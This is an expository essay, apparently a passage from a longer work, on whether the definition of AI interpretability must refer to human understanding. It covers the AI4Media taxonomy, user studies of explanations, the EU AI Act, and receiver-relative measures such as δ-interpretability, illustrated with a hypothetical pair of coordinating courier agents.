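# Must interpretability mean human understanding? The dispute over the definition and the case of multi-agent systems

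## The question, the terms and the roundtable that raised it

In artificial intelligence research, a system is interpretable, roughly, when someone or something can assign meaning to its workings and outputs and use that meaning. The subject developed around machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to data instead of following rules written by hand. Deep learning, the most successful branch, produces models with so many internal numbers that even their builders cannot follow how they reach a given answer. Researchers call such models black boxes, and work on interpreting them has grown fast. In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) counted more than three times as many papers on interpretable or explainable AI in 2020 as in 2010.

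Under many definitions, a system is interpretable if people can understand it. The need for human understanding is obvious for a model that advises a doctor, but it becomes awkward as a requirement when AI systems deal mainly with each other.

Suppose a courier firm runs two AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little supervision. One tracks the vans and the other tracks which parcels are ready in the warehouse. They plan each day's deliveries by exchanging short strings of numbers, in a code that developed while they were trained together. Both use the code correctly. When the warehouse agent sends a certain string, the van agent reroutes a van, and the right parcels are waiting at the dock. No one at the firm can read the code. Is the system interpretable?

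The agents' code is not interpretable if the word means understandable to people. It may be interpretable if only the intended reader has to understand it, since that reader is the van agent, which seems to. But the van agent may have linked a string to a route without any grasp of why the warehouse agent sent it. If interpretable means that the strings can be translated into something with a meaning, the answer depends on the code, regardless of who reads it.

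### The terms

The receiver is the person or system that is supposed to do the understanding. For the courier firm, that could be the dispatcher, an outside auditor, a simpler model or the other agent. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that anyone asking whether a system is interpretable should also ask to whom. A bank clerk who uses a loan model and an applicant the bank has rejected want different things from the model, and the bank may not want the applicant to understand it too well.

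An explanation is whatever a system or its designers produce to make a decision easier to interpret: a list of the inputs that weighed most, say, or a simplified copy of the model, or a sentence of text. Tomsett and colleagues keep this apart from an interpretation, which is the understanding that the receiver gains from it. The receiver may gain none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for working out what goes on inside AI models, includes a measure of how much an explanation helps:

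Expl-Utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

People try to predict what a model will do on cases held back for the test, with and without the explanation. If they are right 60% of the time without it and 75% with it, the explanation has a utility of 0.15. If the two figures are equal, the explanation was useless for this purpose, even if it reads well. The survey pairs this measure with a check on whether different people interpret the same explanation the same way.

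Transparency is harder to define, because engineers and lawyers use the word differently. To engineers, Graziani and colleagues write, a system is transparent when people know what its components do and can simulate its behaviour, as they can with a small decision tree. In EU law it has meant providing meaningful information about the logic involved. They compare this to a car, where the engineer thinks of pistons and the legislator thinks of what a driver knows about starting, stopping and steering. Engineers therefore treat transparency as an objective property of the machine, while lawyers let it vary with what the reader already knows, so the dispute over whether interpretability depends on the receiver also arises for transparency.

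Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the system computes. One measure, described by Graziani and colleagues, is the correlation between the importance each input has in the model and the importance the explanation assigns to it. A clear explanation can be unfaithful. Graziani and colleagues cite work by Aïvodji and co-authors, who showed in 2019 that one can produce a set of fair-looking rules to represent an unfair model, a trick they named fairwashing. An English summary of the courier agents' strings could likewise be easy to read but describe something other than the plan the agents made.

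A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact in a shared task or environment, each acting on its own information and goals. Graziani and colleagues list four traits, any or all of which such agents may have: they act without direct human control, interact with other agents and with people, react to their surroundings, and take the initiative to pursue a goal.

### The roundtable

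The dispute over whether "human" belongs in the definition became pressing in a group that was trying to settle the vocabulary permanently. The group was AI4Media, an EU-funded research project on AI for the media sector, whose partners included engineers, lawyers, sociologists, ethicists and human rights defenders. Two of its researchers, Mara Graziani and Vincent Andrearczyk, recalled in Computer Vision News' *A New Definition of Interpretability* (2022) that the partners noticed they were using different terms for the same goals, so they called in experts.

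The meeting took place online on 29 April 2021, from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m., according to AI4Media's announcement, *Towards a Global Taxonomy of Interpretable AI* (2021). The organisers invited 18 experts from institutions in eight countries, six of them European. Seven twelve-minute talks were each followed by three minutes of questions, and then a panel of five took questions from the audience. The resulting article covers law, ethics, cognitive psychology, machine learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit rules and symbols), sociology, labour rights and healthcare research.

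Graziani and colleagues write that they chose the experts by publication record, interest and availability, including at least one person from outside the project for each discipline, and that they did not pick people to steer the discussion towards an agreed result. There is no reason to doubt this, but 18 people who were available for a morning are not a survey of the field, and any authority the definition has comes from the care taken by the people who worked on it afterwards.

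That work took much longer than the meeting. Graziani and Andrearczyk reviewed the literature and found that even papers within one technical field contradicted each other. They then spent months looking for common ground with philosophers, social scientists, ethicists and cognitive scientists, and revised the definition again after comments from the journal *Artificial Intelligence Review*. The journal published the article, with sixteen authors, in September 2022. *Article on a global taxonomy of interpretable AI published in AI Review*, a notice from the research group MedGIFT, presents the definition as an outcome of the April debate, which considerably simplifies how it was developed.

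Computer Vision News reported in December 2022 that at least a month of back and forth went into the single question of whether the definition had to be linked directly to human understanding. The hard case was AI systems made up of cooperating agents. These agents need some kind of interpretability among themselves when they exchange information and plan decisions, which a definition requiring human understanding would exclude. The paper's methods section describes the roundtable but not the argument that followed.

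### Two definitions in one article

The article contains two definitions, and they do not quite match.

Graziani and colleagues draw on ordinary usage, in which a thing is interpretable if one can find its meaning, and on mathematical logic. There, following Alfred Tarski and his co-authors, to interpret a theory is to translate it into another while keeping its theorems valid. They combine the two into a general definition of interpretability as the capacity to give a thing a meaning by translating it without changing its original validity. The definition does not refer to a human or any other receiver.

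The next definition, for AI, is the one the magazine and the research group passed on to their readers. Under it, an AI system is interpretable if someone can put its working principles and outcomes into "human-understandable language" without making the system less valid.

Graziani and colleagues present the second definition as following from the first, once one has clarified what is to be translated. That clarification accounts for the working principles and outcomes, but not for "human-understandable language", which specifies what they are translated into. The first definition had left that open. Graziani and colleagues justify this requirement, which took the month to argue over, by saying that people need interpretability to understand how a system arrives at its output. That may be a good reason to add the requirement, but it doesn't show that the requirement follows from the first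 definition.

Suppose an engineer finds an exact translation of the courier agents' strings into formulas of a formal language, thousands of terms long, that a planning program can use but no person could follow. The general definition covers this case, but the definition for AI covers it only if someone can translate the formulas further, into language that people understand.

The meaning of "validity" also changes slightly from logic to neural networks. In logic, validity is a property of theorems, and a translation either preserves them or fails. Graziani and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, researchers relax this standard for neural networks and accept approximations that preserve the system's validity as far as possible.

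Graziani and colleagues also relax the human requirement later in the same article. Their taxonomy gives each field its own variants, and the entry for symbolic AI refers to explanations "in symbolic language" without mentioning people. In a section headed "Not only humans", they observe that agents built on machine learning can be opaque to other agents as well as to their human users, and that this damages both the individual agent's reputation and trust in the whole system. They write that explanations may be directed at people or at other virtual agents, and that an agent can tailor them to the background of either. They cite a 2020 paper by Andrea Omicini, *Not just for humans*, and add that most work on explainable agents in recent decades has aimed at human understanding first.

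The compromise has three parts: a general definition with no receiver, a definition for AI with a human receiver, and a section that allows machine receivers for what it calls explanation. It works well enough for a lawyer and an engineer who need to talk about a diagnostic tool, but gives an odd result for the courier agents. The warehouse agent's explanation of its plan to the van agent could pass every test in the "Not only humans" section, and the system would still not count as interpretable.

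Graziani told Computer Vision News that the definition was not final, and Andrearczyk added that others could still challenge and adapt it.

### Who the receiver is in earlier definitions

The article also collects earlier definitions from the machine learning literature, mostly in paraphrase. Among them are those of Biran and Cotton (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), Montavon and co-authors (2018), Mittelstadt and co-authors (2019), Murdoch and co-authors (2019), Ciatto and co-authors (2020) and Palacio and co-authors (2021), along with those of Tomsett and colleagues and of Tim Miller, who reviewed the social science of explanation in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Sorted by receiver, they look like this:

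| Receiver | Whose definition | What interpretability is, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Biran and Cotton | A human can understand the system's operations, by introspection or through an explanation |
| Human | Doshi-Velez and Kim | The ability to explain or present something in terms a human understands |
| Human | Montavon and co-authors | A mapping of an abstract concept into a domain that a human can make sense of |
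| Human | Mittelstadt and co-authors | The degree to which humans can comprehend a model or decision |
| Observer | Miller, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* | The degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision |
| Agent | Tomsett and colleagues | The level to which an agent gains and can use what a system discloses and explains |
| Explainee | Ciatto and co-authors | Giving an object a subjective meaning that the explainee can interpret |
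| None | Murdoch and co-authors | The extraction of relevant knowledge about relationships contained in data |
| None | Palacio and co-authors | Assigning meaning to an explanation |

These nine definitions don't show how common each view is, and some are hard to classify. Cynthia Rudin's 2019 definition would need two rows, because it counts a model as interpretable if its form either makes it useful to someone or obeys what is known about the structure of the domain. Palacio and co-authors define interpretability without mentioning a receiver, but their definition of explaining includes a "human consumer".

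It is also unclear how much can be inferred from the choice of words. Tomsett and colleagues chose "agent" with some thought, since they expected people to fill most of the roles around a system for now and machines to take over more of them later. Miller's "observer" looks more like an accident. He credits his definition to Biran and Cotton, whose version refers to a human, at least as Graziani and colleagues paraphrase it. Two years later, *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) quoted Miller's sentence with "human" in place of "observer". Apparently the receiver changed twice, and nobody argued for either change. Authors thinking only of human readers would hardly notice the difference, so either word in a definition from those years is weak evidence that its author considered machines and chose to include or exclude them.

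### Three views

More deliberate positions exist, and they come down to three.

Under a human-tied definition, a system is interpretable only if people can understand it. Graziani and colleagues define interpretability for AI this way. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), a more recent paper in the same spirit, proposes that language models should actively help their users develop an understanding of how the models work. It treats the growth of human understanding as valuable in itself, beyond any use in finding errors.

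A receiver-relative definition makes a system interpretable *to* a stated receiver, which may be a machine. Tomsett and colleagues held this view in 2018, and it is still current. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability relative to a "target entity", such as an expert, a group of humans, an idealised user or other AIs. The paper then refers to this entity as a human "without loss of generality", meaning that the choice does not affect the argument. This is harmless as notation, but the choice can affect whether a model counts as interpretable. One of the paper's premises is that the model must combine concepts only in ways that the receiver can feasibly reason about. Its example of a failure is a rule with a thousand conditions, which no person could meaningfully process but a machine might well. A model with such a rule could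 therefore be interpretable to a program and not to a person.

A receiver-free definition mentions only properties of the system, or of a translation of it. Graziani and colleagues' general definition qualifies. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) comes close. It treats interpretability as mainly a feature of a model's form, so Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. But it also describes interpretability as an "ability to understand" a model's inner workings, which requires someone who has that ability.

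These views seldom lead to different verdicts when the reader is a doctor or a loan applicant, but they do when agents work together. The differences depend on three practical questions. The first is whether agents have to interpret one another's reasons to plan jointly, or whether signals that merely produce the right behaviour are enough. The second is how much coordination suffers, if at all, when agents have to write in words that people can read. The third is whether a machine that can read the agents' messages could explain them faithfully to people, in which case nobody at the courier firm would need to learn the code.

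## The view that interpretable means understandable to people

In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) start with Merriam-Webster's definition of "interpret", which is to explain or to present in understandable terms. For machine learning systems, they add "to a human". They also set out what people need explanations for, and the best case for tying interpretability to human understanding begins with those needs.

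### Why a person has to check

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that many systems need no explanation. Ad servers, machines that sort mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance systems all run without human intervention. They need no explanation either because a bad result does little harm or because engineers have studied and tested the problem so thoroughly that people trust the system without one. Explanation becomes necessary, they argue, when the builders could not state the problem completely, because the system can then do exactly what they asked and still do something they would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

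An incomplete problem statement is different from an uncertain estimate. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is and plan around it, but nobody can calculate the effect of a consideration left out of the problem. A clinical system may aim to lower cholesterol without regard to whether patients will take the drugs. A lender may want its model to be fair but have no complete definition of fairness to give it. The designers of a complex machine can't list every situation in which it might fail. In such cases, Doshi-Velez and Kim write, explanations are one way to make the gaps visible "to us".

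*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) traces the demand to a similar source, the difference between the score a model learns to maximise and what its users care about. It describes a model by Caruana and co-authors that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. Asthma patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. More records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have treated those patients last. A doctor who sees the rule can tell at once that something is wrong.

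This suggests a stronger argument for a human reader than either paper spells out. Suppose a second program reads the model's explanation in the doctor's place. If someone has given the program a list of things to look for, the same list could have gone into the model's goals or tests, so the explanation adds little. The program also has no reason to look for anything important that the list leaves out, whereas a person can object to things they never thought to write down.

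The argument was stronger in 2017 than it is now, because a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing can also identify concerns that nobody listed. But someone still has to decide whether those are the right concerns, and that decision is about as hard to specify in advance as the original problem.

The courier firm from the previous section may have forgotten to tell its agents that vans shouldn't queue outside a primary school at three in the afternoon. The van agent could understand every string the warehouse agent sends and never object, since its own goals have the same gap. But if the agents' mistakes do little harm, or the firm has tested them exhaustively, then by Doshi-Velez and Kim's reasoning they need no explanation, like the postal sorters. This gives holders of the human-tied view a decent answer to the case that held up the roundtable for a month. They can call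 the agents reliable or well coordinated, and keep "interpretable" for systems that a person may need to check.

### What there is to understand

Lipton mainly complains that researchers call their models interpretable without saying what they mean by the word. He finds that they use it in several senses, and a model can be interpretable in one sense but not in another.

The strictest version of this view is simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the model's inputs and internal numbers and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. A short decision tree meets this standard, but a tree with thousands of branches does not, and neither does a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs) with thousands of inputs. Lipton therefore denies that trees and linear models are interpretable by nature. A compact neural network might be easier to follow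 than a large model of either kind.

Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Each input, number and calculation should make sense by itself, as when one branch of a decision tree covers all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Lipton warns against relying on this too much. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so a weight that seems intuitive may just reflect the choice of inputs.

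Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on new data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep learning.

The last kind of interpretability is post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a decision after it is made but may not show how the model works. The explanation can be a sentence of text, a picture of what the model responded to, or a similar case, such as an earlier tumour that looked like this one. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this sense. Nobody can follow the steps in a colleague's brain that lead to a decision, and the process by which people explain their decisions may be separate from the process by which they make them.

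Simulatability provides one of the better arguments for tying interpretability to people. Lipton admits that a "reasonable" time for stepping through a model's calculations is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the vagueness within several orders of magnitude. Those limits don't apply to computers, and any computer with enough memory can step through every calculation of any model by running it. A definition that lets a machine do the simulating therefore needs some other limit, or every model would meet it.

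Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* supports this view with research from psychology and philosophy, drawing on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to one another. People usually ask why something happened instead of something else they expected. If a program labels a picture as a spider and the user expected a beetle, it is enough to point out that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. People also choose one or two causes from many, and they find a cause more satisfying than a probability. They fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes, as they do in conversation.

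Miller concludes that a program does not explain a decision just by printing out the whole chain of causes behind it, because most people could not use the printout. The printout might still be very useful to another program.

It is less clear how far Miller's findings support defining interpretability as human understanding. His review covered only explanations that an agent gives to a person, so it was unlikely to find anything about machine listeners. A machine agent with limited time and its own model of the world might also do better with a short answer to the question it asked. The findings are a strong reason to test explanations on people when people will use them.

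### Tests on people

Doshi-Velez and Kim noticed that much of the field judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They had some sympathy with this standard because it relied on the judgment of people, who they thought were the right test subjects. But it gave no way to compare methods, so they proposed three levels of evaluation.

The most convincing way to test interpretability is to have experts do the real job. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers should test whether doctors diagnose better with it, using explanations written by other people as the baseline. This is slow and expensive. A cheaper test gives laypeople a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (known as forward simulation), or say what would have to change in the input for the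 model to give a different answer. The cheapest test involves no people. Researchers score the model on a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as how few inputs it uses.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think computed stand-ins for human judgments of interpretability work best once experiments with people have shown that the kind of model in question is understandable. The computed scores are meaningful only because of those earlier experiments.

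Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, show what can go wrong without such tests. In four experiments, 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. The model used either two features of each flat (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight, and participants either saw its weights as well or saw only its prediction.

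In the first experiment, 1,250 people each used one of these four versions or had no model. After practising on ten flats, those with a model went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, as expected. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though everyone would have done better on typical flats by copying the predictions.

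The last flat was deliberately unusual, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model added $350,000 per bathroom, it set the price far too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't.

The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, but not in a third, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that all the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the flat's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message in red saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse than the black-box group when there was no message, but the two groups did not differ significantly when there was one.

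A test on the model alone could not have found this, because the predictions were identical in every condition and the difference came from what participants noticed and overlooked. A proxy measure that rewards few inputs and visible weights would have given the two-feature model the highest score. That score would have accurately reflected how well people could predict the model's output, but overstated how well they could correct its mistakes.

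The result is also a problem for the human-tied view, because the case for a human reader depends on people catching what the designers left out. A flat with more bathrooms than bedrooms is such an omission, and seeing how the model worked made people worse at correcting for it. But the participants were laypeople, paid a fixed fee of a few dollars at most to price flats. Transparency worked well for the researchers, who had the training and time to use it. They chose the test case after seeing from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms.

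Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied the quality of the explanation. They showed 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, wiggly curves and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. A heatmap highlighted the stretch of the curve that the AI had supposedly relied on. Nobody told the participants that a peak there meant A and a valley meant B. They had 20 practice curves with feedback and then 20 test curves without it.

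The researchers used no actual AI. They set the rule themselves, so they knew what a perfect explanation would look like and could degrade it by a known amount by shifting the highlighted stretch sideways. Each participant saw explanations of only one quality level. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap of the heatmap with the true stretch | Average accuracy on the test | Participants who could name the rule |
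|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Between 70% and 55%, Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more. An automatic measure of correctness would correctly rate the 70% heatmaps well above the 55% ones, but the people using them could barely make sense of either.

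Even among the 51 participants given perfect explanations, only 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, and many of the others did little better than guess. Twelve of those 23 could name the rule, nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern.

### What the law requires

Unlike software, a patient or a loan applicant may have a right to an explanation. Lipton discussed earlier EU rules that seemed to promise such a right and also suggested that people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions. He argued that contesting a decision requires an explanation whose claims someone could show to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are. An explanation given as a string of numbers is hard to contest in this way.

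The EU's AI Act bears more directly on the definition. Article 13, as adopted, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, though this duty has yet to take effect. The Act defines a deployer as a person, company, public authority or other body that uses a system under its own authority. Article 14 adds that the people a deployer assigns to oversight must be able to interpret the output correctly.

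A bank might use one agent to score loan applicants, which the Act treats as a high-risk use, and a second agent to set interest rates from those scores. The second agent may handle the scores well, but it is neither a person nor a body in law, so it can't be the deployer. The bank is. On a plain reading, then, the bank must be *able* to interpret the scores even if no employee ever looks at them. The two articles do not require anyone to interpret every score, or the agents to write to each other in English.

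It is harder to say what counts as output. If the bank bought both agents as a single product, a regulator might treat the scores as internal data and only the interest rate as output. Article 13 would then have little bearing on how the agents communicate, however much their exchange affects the applicant.

The legal argument is a strong reason to keep such systems understandable to people, since someone has to answer for the decisions. It is weaker support for the claim that "interpretable" means understandable to people. Article 13 specifies who must be able to interpret the output, and a law can do that whether or not the word's definition refers to people.

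### Which people?

One problem with defining interpretability as "understandable to a human" is that people differ in what they can understand. The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, defines interpretability in the broad sense by what people can understand, and then distinguishes between audiences. He reserves "explainability" for explanations usable by ordinary people, such as a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis. Interpretability in the narrower sense is for theorists and can be quite technical.

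Theorists distinguish several kinds of interpretability. Behavioural interpretability studies a system's inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability studies its internals, including the algorithms it runs and the things it represents. Within the study of representations, Chalmers separates concepts from propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. The difference matters for safety because a researcher who finds the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system doesn't yet know whether it represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even finding a whole proposition doesn't show whether the system has it as a goal or only as a belief about the world.

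Chalmers would like researchers to build systems that log an AI's relevant beliefs and goals over time, a project he calls thought logging. He chooses these terms largely because people already understand one another in terms of beliefs and desires, though he accepts that AI may need more refined categories. The terms suit human readers in general, but a log that satisfies a theorist might still be useless to a patient.

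People differ not only in expertise but also in how much time they have and how much they learn from the same explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a doctor at the bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one. Baer and colleagues gave people with similar schooling the same perfect explanations, and some mastered the task while others made no progress. Anyone who applies the definition therefore still has to ask Tomsett and colleagues' question, "to whom?", because "human" limits the range of receivers without specifying one.

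Holders of the view can reply that many useful words are defined by what people can do. "Audible", for example, means that people can hear something. Hearing varies from person to person, but nobody calls a dog whistle audible just because dogs can hear it. The reply is fair, but it would be stronger if researchers had measured the normal range of human understanding as thoroughly as doctors have measured the normal range of hearing.

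Persuasion is a more serious problem, because people can feel that they understand when they don't. In Baer and colleagues' study, 37% of participants who had the worst explanations agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they were barely better than chance at predicting the AI's behavior. Miller points out in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that if the aim of an explanation is to win trust, a convincing but less likely account may work better than the true cause. Lipton raised the same concern, asking how anyone could prove an explanation correct and not "merely appeasing".

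The version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* in *Communications of the ACM* describes a system in which one model chooses the actions and another puts the strategy into words. The second model is trained on human players' explanations, so it learns to sound like a human player whether or not the first model reasons like one.

Forward simulation helps, though it doesn't catch everything. A reassuring explanation that gives people the wrong idea of what a system will do should show up as errors in their predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told participants how a "robot", in fact a language model, had answered a yes/no question. Participants then predicted the robot's answer to an altered version, regardless of what they themselves thought the answer was. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?"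 They predicted first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it, for 50 questions with seven alterations each.

The explanations made people's predictions more accurate, and language models that took the same test also improved. Yet Hong and Roth cite earlier work showing that such explanations can fail to match the process that produced the answer. An explanation can evidently help people predict what a model will do without reliably explaining why.

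The natural way to keep fluent but false explanations from counting is to require that an explanation be faithful to the system as well as understandable, much as the roundtable's definition requires validity. But one checks faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the system, whether or not anyone can understand the explanation, so part of what makes a system interpretable would then have nothing to do with people.

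On this view, a system's interpretability can also change when its readers do, which is strange for a property of the system. If the courier firm sends its dispatcher on a course to learn the agents' code, the system becomes understandable to a human although nothing in it has changed. If the dispatcher then leaves the firm, the system apparently stops being interpretable.

The best reply is that "understandable" refers to what people could understand, whether or not anyone does now. Scholars could not read Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952, but the tablets had been interpretable all along. Likewise, the agents' code is interpretable if a person could learn it.

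But the definition then depends on how much help the person is allowed. Allowing training or the use of a pencil seems fair. A program that translates the strings into English is harder to judge, because the dispatcher who reads the English may understand the code or may only be trusting the translation.

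## The view that interpretability is relative to any receiver, human or machine

One way to handle the question of how much help a reader may have is to test the reader without the help and then with it. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues at IBM based a definition of interpretability on this comparison in *TIP* (2018), a framework they first published in 2017. They call the reader the target model, which can be a person, a linear model or a decision tree. They took the idea from the theory of computation, which classifies formal languages by how powerful a machine has to be to recognise them.

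To apply the definition, one chooses a target model and a task, and measures the target model's error on the task. Then one passes it some information, usually taken from a more complex model that does the task better. The target model may change in response, but it must stay in the same hypothesis class, meaning the set of models of its kind. A linear model must still be a linear model afterwards. Finally, one measures the error again. The procedure that passed on the information is δ-interpretable if

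new error ≤ δ × old error

A lower δ is better. A δ of 0.5 means that the error has at least halved, and a δ of 1 means that it may not have fallen.

Suppose the courier firm's van agent sends a van to the wrong dock on 40 days in 100 without the warehouse agent's strings and on 4 with them, so δ is 0.1 for the van agent. The dispatcher can't read the strings and would be wrong on 40 days with or without them, so δ is 1 for the dispatcher. Both values are correct on the receiver-relative view.

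### Working the numbers

The running example in *TIP* is a 2010 study by Chang and Weiner that predicted people's healthcare costs from their insurance claims. A complex model with 264 groups of diagnoses had an average error equal to 96.52% of average spending. A linear model with 32 broader groups had an error of 103.64%. Chang and Weiner then added 19 of the finer groups to the linear model, and its error fell to 95.83%, slightly below the complex model's. Dividing 95.83 by 103.64 gives a δ of about 0.925.

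The same calculation works when the receiver is a person. In an online study by Lakkaraju and co-authors, 47 students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether a patient had a certain disease. The rules linking symptoms to diseases were either decision sets, in which each rule applies independently, or decision lists, in which a rule applies only if none of the earlier ones do. Dhurandhar and colleagues assumed that students with no rules would guess and get half the answers right.

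| Receiver | Information received | Error before | Error after | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear cost model | 19 finer diagnosis groups | 103.64% | 95.83% | 0.925 |
| Students | Decision sets | 50% (assumed) | 3% | 0.06 |
| Students | Decision lists | 50% (assumed) | 18% | 0.36 |
| Engineer at a chip factory | A list of at most four rules | 20% of wafers out of specification | 19% | 0.95 |

The engineer saw from the rules that something was wrong with certain gas flows and fixed it.

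One scale therefore covers people and machines, but the table should not be read as a ranking. The students' δ is lower than the cost model's partly because their task was easier to improve on. The students' δ also depends on the assumed baseline. If they had known enough medicine to get 70% right without help, the same final scores would give a δ of 0.1 for decision sets and 0.6 for decision lists, so decision sets would still do better. Comparisons are safe when the receiver and the task stay the same. In an early workshop version, *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017) claimed an ordering only in that case.

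After receiving the information, a receiver might do better on ordinary cases but fail badly on slightly altered ones, so the framework has a second parameter, γ, for robustness. It limits the gap between the receiver's error on altered cases and its error on ordinary ones. The gap after the receiver gets the information must be at most γ times the gap before.

In one simulation, Dhurandhar and colleagues used a more flexible model to improve a linear classifier, reducing its error from 0.234 to 0.218. When they flipped some of the labels, the old classifier's error rose by 0.056 to 0.290 and the new one's rose by 0.060 to 0.278. The ratio of these increases, γ, was about 1.07, so the new classifier was slightly less robust than the old one, though more accurate on both sets. In most of the paper's examples, γ is 0 because nobody tested robustness, so the value does not indicate perfect robustness.

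### Keeping the receiver the same

Without the rule about hypothesis classes, anyone could "inform" a linear model by replacing it with the complex one, and every system would be interpretable to every receiver. The rule also sets the limit that simulatability lacked once machines could do the simulating, because a linear model with 32 inputs cannot run a neural network. Researchers have to find something in the network that they can use to change the linear model's weights or its choice of inputs. They cannot use the discovery that two illnesses are expensive only in combination, because the linear model cannot represent it.

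The cost example fits the rule poorly, since a linear model with 19 more inputs is more complex by the standard mathematical measure. Dhurandhar and colleagues admit this, but reply that complexity here depends on what experts consider interpretable, and that experts can handle 19 more variables, though not hundreds. So in the main example of a machine receiver, people decide how far the machine may change.

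This reliance on people grew between the two versions. In 2017, Dhurandhar and colleagues wrote that the target model could have superhuman capabilities and did not need to be interpretable, because it served only as a benchmark. They contrasted this view with that of Doshi-Velez and Kim, for whom the final receiver is always human. In the 2018 revision, the list of possible target models ends with simple models whose decisions are easy to explain, and Dhurandhar and colleagues justify the fixed class by saying that users can often interpret such a model directly.

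In their study of smells, for example, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted whether people would find a molecule's odour pleasant with an error of 0.24. Lasso, a linear method that keeps only a few inputs, had an error of 0.32, which fell to 0.26 when the researchers trained it using the forest's confidence scores. Experts then learned from the improved lasso model rather than from the forest. When shown the features that mattered most to the model, they recognised measures of the molecule's shape and of how charge moves across it, and began further studies.

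Not all the experiments fit that pattern. In a test on small photographs, the receivers were neural networks between a fifth and two thirds the size of the complex one, which people don't find simple, and δ was between 0.87 and 0.89. The fixed class still makes sense for these receivers, because a network's architecture determines its class without any expert's opinion. The view is therefore easier to defend if it justifies the rule by the need to keep the test from being trivial, which applies to any receiver, rather than by what people find simple.

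### To whom, and for what

δ needs a single receiver with a single task, and real systems have several receivers who want different things. Tomsett and colleagues describe six roles that an agent can have in relation to a machine learning system. One of their scenarios is a system that suggests diagnoses and treatments to doctors.

| Role | Relation to the system | In the medical scenario |
|---|---|---|
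| Creator | Builds or owns it | The software company and its medical collaborators |
| Operator | Gives it inputs and receives its outputs | Medical staff |
| Executor | Makes decisions informed by it | The patient or the doctor |
| Decision-subject | Lives with the decision | The patient |
| Data-subject | Supplied personal data for its training | Other patients and research participants |
| Examiner | Audits or investigates it | Staff of a body such as the UK's General Medical Council |

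Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who counts as the executor in a medical decision. A doctor chooses which treatments to recommend and would have to answer for them to an examiner, but the patient makes the final decision, or a parent or guardian does if the patient can't.

The doctor needs explanations that reduce wrong diagnoses. A terminally ill patient may need to know how a treatment would affect their remaining time, and how that compares with living longer. The people whose records trained the system never see its outputs, so explanations of those outputs are no use to them, though they may want to know how their data affects the system. A good δ for the doctor is not evidence that the explanations help any of the others. Tomsett and colleagues consider their definition compatible with δ-interpretability, and the two fit together well because the roles help in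 choosing the receiver and task for which δ is measured.

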